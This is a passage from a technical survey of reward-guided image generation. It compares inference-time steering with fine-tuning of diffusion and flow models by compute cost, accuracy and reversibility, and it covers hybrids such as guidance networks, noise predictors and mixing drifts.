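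The difference may come from the methods' objectives rather than from whether they steer or fine-tune. DRaFT maximises the reward with no penalty, whereas DAS targets the tilted distribution. DAV-KL fine-tunes the model and still had the highest ImageReward in the table, although it was less diverse than DAS. The comparison also did not control for compute.

Zhai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, with similar limits. With GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA won 60% of comparisons with DDPO on Aesthetic Score. It won only 38% against DAS when both had the same running time. So frozen-weight methods can differ from each other as much as they differ from a fine-tuned model.

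Kim and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect more trouble from fine-tuning. Training with a KL penalty minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, which heavily penalises samples where $p^*$ is small but only mildly penalises missing one of the modes of $p^*$. In their experiments with Gaussian mixtures, the fine-tuned models missed modes that DAS found. But this divergence is minimised exactly when $q = p^*$, so the argument applies only when the network can't represent $p^*$ or training stops before reaching it.

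None of these studies compares steering with fine-tuning by regression towards the same tilted distribution, using the same flawed reward, $\lambda$ and compute. The three-Gaussian experiment with Meta Flow Maps tested both on one target, but its reward was the true log-likelihood of the measurement, so there were no errors for either method to exploit.

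## Comparing costs and combining the two uses

Steering and fine-tuning can target the same distribution, so the choice between them often depends on computation. Steering does most of its extra computation each time someone generates a sample, while fine-tuning does most of it once, before the first sample.

### Who pays, and when

The developer of the base model does the pretraining, and perhaps also distills the model into a flow map. Fine-tuning adds a training run for each reward, and normally another for each value of $\lambda$, but sampling then takes no more computation than before. Steering needs no training for a new reward, but whoever runs the sampler has to do extra network evaluations, reward evaluations and usually backward passes for each sample.

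Let $F$ be the cost of one fine-tuning run, and let $c_{\text{steer}}$ and $c_{\text{tuned}}$ be the costs of one sample from each method. Fine-tuning is cheaper once the number of samples for that reward exceeds

$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{steer}}-c_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

Each of the 2024 Adjoint Matching training runs took about 156,000 seconds for 1,000 updates on two 80 GB A100 GPUs, or about 87 GPU hours. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) timed image generation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 40 GB A100s. A fine-tuned model took 5.46 seconds per image, gradient guidance took 121.58, and CoDe, a search method that compares 20 candidates at a time, took 185.26.

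If each image occupied one GPU, guidance takes an extra 116 GPU seconds per image, and fine-tuning uses less total GPU time after about 2,700 images. The next table also gives the break-even point for a shorter run of 250 updates, which took 22 GPU hours.

| Alternative to fine-tuning | Extra GPU seconds per image | Break-even, full run | Break-even, short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDe search | 180 | 1,700 images | 430 images |
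| Gradient guidance, as timed | 116 | 2,700 images | 670 images |
| Gradient guidance at four times the cost of plain sampling | 16 | 19,000 images | 4,800 images |

The last row is included because the timed guidance looks unusually slow. It took 22 times as long as plain sampling, whereas Potaptchik and colleagues count about four units of computation per step for DPS and one for plain sampling. The implementation of guidance alone therefore changes the break-even point by a factor of seven.

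The short run uses less compute but reaches a lower reward. At $\lambda=12500$, the average ImageReward of ODE samples rose from $-0.92$ in the base model to 0.22 after 250 updates and 0.78 after 1,000, so a quarter of the training gave about two thirds of the gain. Trial runs raise the number of images needed for fine-tuning to use less total compute than guidance. Training at three values of $\lambda$ and keeping one model takes 260 GPU hours, which raises that number to 8,100, based on the measured time for guidance.

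These numbers come from two experiments with different base models, although both models produce 512 × 512 images with a similar kind of network. The rule also assumes that the two methods give equally good samples, which may not be true. In the same tests, guidance towards an equal mix of two rewards reached an ImageReward of 0.23, compared with 0.75 for a model fine-tuned on that mix.

The break-even point also depends on the base model. With the Weighted Diamond Maps timings given earlier, 87 GPU hours of training would start to save compute after about 660 images on the FLUX flow map and 32,000 on SANA-Sprint, though training FLUX would surely take longer than that. Waiting time can justify fine-tuning well below the break-even point, because few users of an interactive tool would wait two minutes for an image that a tuned model makes in five seconds.

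### The one-off cost of a stochastic flow map

A stochastic flow map is an extra expense, but it does not depend on the reward. Suppose it costs $G$ and serves $J$ rewards, each with the same number of samples. If steering uses the map and fine-tuning does not, the break-even point for each reward becomes

$$n^* = \frac{F-G/J}{c_{\text{steer}}-c_{\text{tuned}}}.$$

Holderrieth and colleagues say that distilling a large model takes several hours on eight A100s. If "several" means six, $G$ is 48 GPU hours, a little over half of one Adjoint Matching run. Counting these hours lowers the break-even point by 55% with one reward but by less than 6% with ten, so a team that expects to use many rewards can almost ignore the compute for the map.

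Training the ImageNet map of Potaptchik and colleagues also took little compute compared with pretraining, judging by the iteration counts given earlier. Each iteration used more compute than a pretraining iteration, though, because the batches were larger and the loss also evaluates a teacher network.

When fine-tuning uses the same map, $G$ appears on both sides and cancels, so we can compare the two uses in network evaluations without considering hardware. If a steering step with $N$ draws counts as $1+4N$ units, one training example for Meta Flow Maps fine-tuning takes about seven: four for the draw and its reward gradient, one for the base drift and two for updating the student. Suppose training takes 5,000 updates with 256 examples each, or about 9 million units. Steering an image for 250 steps adds 1,000 units with one draw per step and 32,000 with 32 draws. Fine-tuning would then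 take less total compute after about 9,000 images with one draw per step, or 280 with 32 draws. More accurate steering takes more draws, so it lowers the number of images needed to reach that point.

### Accuracy on one shared target

Compute would matter less if one use were clearly more accurate. The only direct comparison on a shared target is the three-Gaussian inverse problem from the work on Meta Flow Maps. The base distribution is an equal mixture of three round Gaussians with variance 0.5, centred at $(-3,-3)$, $(0,0)$ and $(3,3)$. The measurement is $1.2x_1-0.8x_2$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2, and the observed value is $-1$.

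Bayes' rule changes the clusters' shares to 57%, 37% and 6% and narrows each cluster into a streak about five times as long as it is wide. A sampler therefore has to get both the shares and the narrow shape right.

In the results given earlier, fine-tuning has the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance (0.20, against 0.29 for gradient-free steering), while gradient-free steering has the lowest MMD (0.0064, against 0.017).

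The measures disagree because they penalise different mistakes. The Wasserstein distance depends on how far samples would have to move, so it is sensitive to samples in the wrong cluster. Putting 5% of the samples in the second streak when they belong in the first would by itself give a sliced distance of about 0.3. MMD compares samples through a similarity that falls to zero with distance, so it hardly distinguishes a far miss from a very far one. With a narrow similarity function, however, it is sensitive to blur. The scores would fit a fine-tuned model that gets the proportions nearly right but draws the streaks slightly too wide, and a gradient-free sampler that draws the streaks more accurately but gets the proportions wrong. Other combinations of errors could produce the same scores.

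Both steering estimators, using only two to four draws per step, also beat the Twisted Diffusion Sampler with 4,096 particles.

All methods took 1,000 steps, but each sample required 1,000 evaluations with the fine-tuned model, 257,000 with gradient-free steering and 513,000 with gradient-based steering. On this problem, fine-tuning therefore needed far fewer evaluations per sample, with no clear loss of accuracy. However, a two-dimensional problem with a small network is an easy test. A network that can represent the tilted drift here might not be able to do so for images.

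### A guidance network beside a frozen base

Fine-tuning changes the whole base model to store a correction that may be much simpler than the model. One can instead freeze the base model, train a separate network to output the correction, and add the two outputs during sampling. Sampling then resembles steering, but a trained network provides the value gradient, so no posterior draws or reward model are needed at that stage.

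In *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Doob’s Matching*, Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) learn $h_t(x)=e^{V_t(x)}$, the expected exponentiated reward from state $x$. Because $h_t$ is a conditional mean, they can fit it by least-squares regression, predicting the exponentiated reward of a clean sample from its noisy state. The correction is $\nabla\log h_t = \nabla h_t/h_t$. For example, take the toy data of $+1$ and $-1$, with a reward of 1 at $-1$ and 0 at $+1$. At $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$, $h_t$ is 1.46 and its slope is $-1.35$, so the correction is $-0.92$, the same as the value gradient found earlier.

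But a network can fit $h$ well and still have the wrong slope. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 that completes 80 cycles per unit of $x$ barely changes the squared error, yet changes the slope by up to 5. To discourage these ripples, Chang and colleagues add a gradient-size penalty to the loss. The penalty also makes the fit slightly flatter than the true function, so it has to shrink as the training set grows.

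They prove that both $h$ and its gradient converge at known rates, and they bound the Wasserstein distance between the sampler's output and the tilted distribution. The method uses only reward values. It is supported by a proof but not by experiments. The regression targets $e^{r}$ still vary enormously when $\lambda$ is large, as do the weights in weighted flow matching.

DEFT, which Denker and colleagues introduced in 2024, also freezes the base but learns the correction directly. Chang and colleagues point out that this requires samples from the tilted distribution, which are usually unavailable. Inverse problems are an exception. Blurring a clean photograph produces a measurement for which that photograph is a valid posterior sample, so a collection of photographs provides as many training pairs as needed. With such pairs and enough capacity, the optimum of the regression is the tilted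 drift. There is no comparable supply of samples for a preference reward.

Training a network for a single reward is also worthwhile only if the benefits justify the compute used to train it. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards*, consider training one for every reward too compute-intensive, and say the network also introduces its own errors. Their method uses guidance that needs little compute where that works and a learned correction elsewhere.

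The guidance that needs less compute adds up the gradients of several rewards, each evaluated at the posterior mean. Yu and colleagues derive a bound on its error, and one term in the bound grows with the number of pairs of rewards and the angle between their gradients. At each step, the sampler computes one minus the average cosine between the gradients. This is 0 if they all point in the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular, and 2 for two rewards with opposite gradients. A high value shifts the sampler from this guidance to the learned network.

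On a robot manipulation task, this raised success from 9% to 61% and cut constraint violations by 78%. It also improved identity preservation in edited images of people by 25.4%. The stated target is the tilted distribution, which the method does not reach exactly. The learned network estimates the return of the current deterministic trajectory rather than the value function $V_t$, and the low-compute guidance keeps the bias of the posterior mean wherever the gradients agree. Unlike the other two designs, the method also needs the reward models during sampling.

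### Predicting better starting noise

A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into one image, so changing the distribution of the noise is enough to change the distribution of the images. Let $g$ be the frozen sampler, and draw the starting noise from

$$p^*_0(x_0)\propto p_0(x_0)\,e^{r(g(x_0))}.$$

For any function $f$, the average of $f(g(x_0))$ under this density is proportional to the average of $f(x)e^{r(x)}$ under the base model, so the images follow the tilted distribution exactly. Some kinds of fine-tuning suffer from initial value function bias because they leave the distribution of the starting noise unchanged. Sampling the noise from this density avoids that bias because it applies the entire tilt to the noise.

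That density is hard to sample. One solution is to train a network that turns ordinary Gaussian noise into noise from $p_0^*$. In the worked Gaussian example, the network only has to add 1 to the noise. In the toy case, the sampler sends negative starts to $-1$ and positive starts to $+1$, and the target gives $-1$ a probability of 73%. The network must then move every start between 0 and 0.62 below zero and keep the rest on their original side of zero.

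HyperNoise, by Eyring and colleagues (2025), is a network that predicts better noise for a frozen generator. In the GenEval comparison by Holderrieth and colleagues, it raised SANA-Sprint's score from 0.70 to 0.75 and the time per image from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. That is a little under half of ReNO's gain, in about a hundredth of the time. GenEval doesn't measure the distribution of images, so these results do not show whether the predicted noise follows $p_0^*$. Training a network only to raise the reward would push it toward returning the same few high-scoring noise vectors.

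### Training a student on steered samples

Steering the frozen model can also produce images for training a student with the ordinary flow-model loss. The drift of the training distribution minimizes that loss, so if the steered images follow the tilted distribution, the student's optimum is the tilted drift.

If they don't, the student learns the sampler's errors. It would learn the distribution that rescaled gradients produce if trained on images steered with them, or the Best-of-$N$ distribution if trained on images picked by Best-of-$N$. Training on weighted samples brings back uneven weights, the main problem of weighted flow matching.

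Generating the data can take more compute than other kinds of fine-tuning. At 121.58 seconds each, 10,000 steered images take 338 GPU hours, about four times as much as an Adjoint Matching run. At 10 seconds each, they take 28 GPU hours, which is competitive. The student saves compute only after users have requested slightly more images than went into its training set, plus enough to offset the training itself. The approach suits a service that already steers and can keep the results. DAV, the method of Lee and colleagues, repeats the cycle, starting each new search from the improved model.

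The reward can also be split between the two uses. Tilting by $r_1$ and then by $r_2$ gives the same distribution as tilting by $r_1+r_2$, because the exponentials multiply. A developer could fine-tune once for a general quality reward that every user wants, and each user could then steer the tuned model towards a more specific reward. Potaptchik and colleagues note that the tuned drift can serve as a teacher for a new stochastic flow map. That map would draw endpoints from the tilted posterior, which steering the tuned model requires.

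Dividing the tilt makes the value gradient easier to estimate. In the earlier case, one ending in a thousand has a reward of 7, and 32 draws miss it 97% of the time. If fine-tuning has already supplied half the tilt, the rare ending has a probability of about 3%, and 32 draws miss it only 35% of the time. However, errors in the tuned model become errors in the base of the second tilt.

### Mixing the base and the tuned model

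After fine-tuning, a user may want a weaker or stronger effect than the one the model learned. A simple way to adjust it is to keep both models, run both at every step and mix their drifts:

$$b^{\text{mix}}_t = (1-w)\,b_t + w\,b^*_t = b_t + w\,\eta_t\nabla V_t.$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the base model, and $w=1$ gives the tuned one. This requires no further training. Reinforcement Learning Guidance and Diffusion Blend are two such methods.

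Cheng and colleagues intend $w$ to act like changing the reward multiplier from $\lambda$ to $w\lambda$. This is exact in the worked Gaussian example with reward $r(x)=x$, where the value gradient is proportional to $\lambda$, but not in general. In the toy case at $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$, the exact corrections are $-0.92$ at $\lambda=1$ and $-2.73$ at $\lambda=4$. A model tuned at $\lambda=4$ and mixed with $w=\frac14$ therefore has a correction of $-0.68$, about a quarter weaker than the exact correction at $\lambda=1$.

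Setting $w>1$ is riskier. A model tuned at $\lambda=1$ and mixed with $w=4$ has a correction of $-3.70$. The resulting drift points toward an average endpoint of $-1.39$, although no data lie below $-1$.

The same arithmetic can combine several rewards. Diffusion Blend fine-tunes one model per reward and averages their drifts with weights that the user picks during sampling. This too is approximate, since the value function of a sum of rewards is not the sum of their value functions. Suppose one toy model is fine-tuned on a reward of 1 for samples at $-1$, and another on a reward of 1 for samples at $+1$. An equal mix of these rewards is constant, so the correct adjustment is zero, but the two models' adjustments are $-0.92$ and $+0.60$, which average to $-0.16$.

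Cheng and colleagues bound this kind of error. The error is small when the noisy state predicts the reward well, and it vanishes if moving the state shifts the distribution of possible rewards without changing its shape. Both conditions become more realistic late in sampling. Cheng and colleagues warn that the method might fail when regularisation is very weak (large $\lambda$).

Their main test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 25 test prompts about coloured objects, and two rewards: ImageReward and VILA, a model that scores aesthetic quality. The following results are for an equal mix of the two rewards.

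| Method | ImageReward | VILA | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.22 | −0.15 | 5.46 |
| Fine-tuned on this exact mix | 0.75 | 0.34 | 5.46 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.70 | 0.32 | 11.11 |
| Rewarded Soup | 0.38 | 0.04 | 5.46 |
| CoDe search | 0.60 | 0.01 | 185.26 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.23 | 0.23 | 121.58 |

Diffusion Blend scored close to a model trained specifically for the mix. Rewarded Soup, which averages the two models' weights instead of their drifts, did much worse, though it runs only one network. The test is narrow and measures only rewards, so a good score doesn't show that the mixed drift samples the intended tilted distribution. In a separate test of the strength setting, Diffusion Blend's average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each strength.

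The break-even rule also applies to blending. Blending two models adds 5.65 seconds per image, and a training run takes 87 GPU hours, so training a dedicated model for one mix saves GPU time only after about 55,000 images. Blending saves more training as the number of rewards grows. Covering all mixes in steps of 0.1 takes 11 separately trained models for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four, whereas blending needs two, three and four. However, blending requires holding all of its models in memory and running each one at every step.

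### Changing one's mind later

The designs differ in how easily someone can undo the change or switch rewards, and in whether sampling requires the reward model.

| Design | How to undo it | What a new reward requires | Reward model during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Leave out the correction | No training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Load the old weights | A training run | No |
| Doob's matching or DEFT | Switch off the extra network | A new extra network | No |
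| Noise predictor | Use ordinary noise | A new predictor | No |
| Student trained on steered samples | Load the old weights | New steered samples and a training run | No |
| Mixed drifts | Set $w=0$ | One training run, or none for a new mix of old rewards | No |

When the reward is slow to compute, the last column can matter more than everything else. Steering for 250 steps with 32 draws per step scores 8,000 endpoints per sample. If each score required a one-minute physics simulation, a single sample would take more than five days of simulation time. Any design that learns the reward's effect in advance runs its simulations during training and can spread that computation over every later sample. These designs also suit an owner who wants to release an aligned model but keep the reward model private.

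Steering has the advantage when the reward is likely to change, for instance because people keep finding errors in it. With steering, a corrected reward model takes effect on the next image, while every trained design must be retrained. Until then, mixing can partly reduce the effect of the errors. In the earlier example with the overrated garbled picture, setting $w=\frac12$ on a model tuned at $\lambda=5$ would cut that picture's share from 17% to 0.09% if mixing were exact, but it would also make striking pictures rarer.
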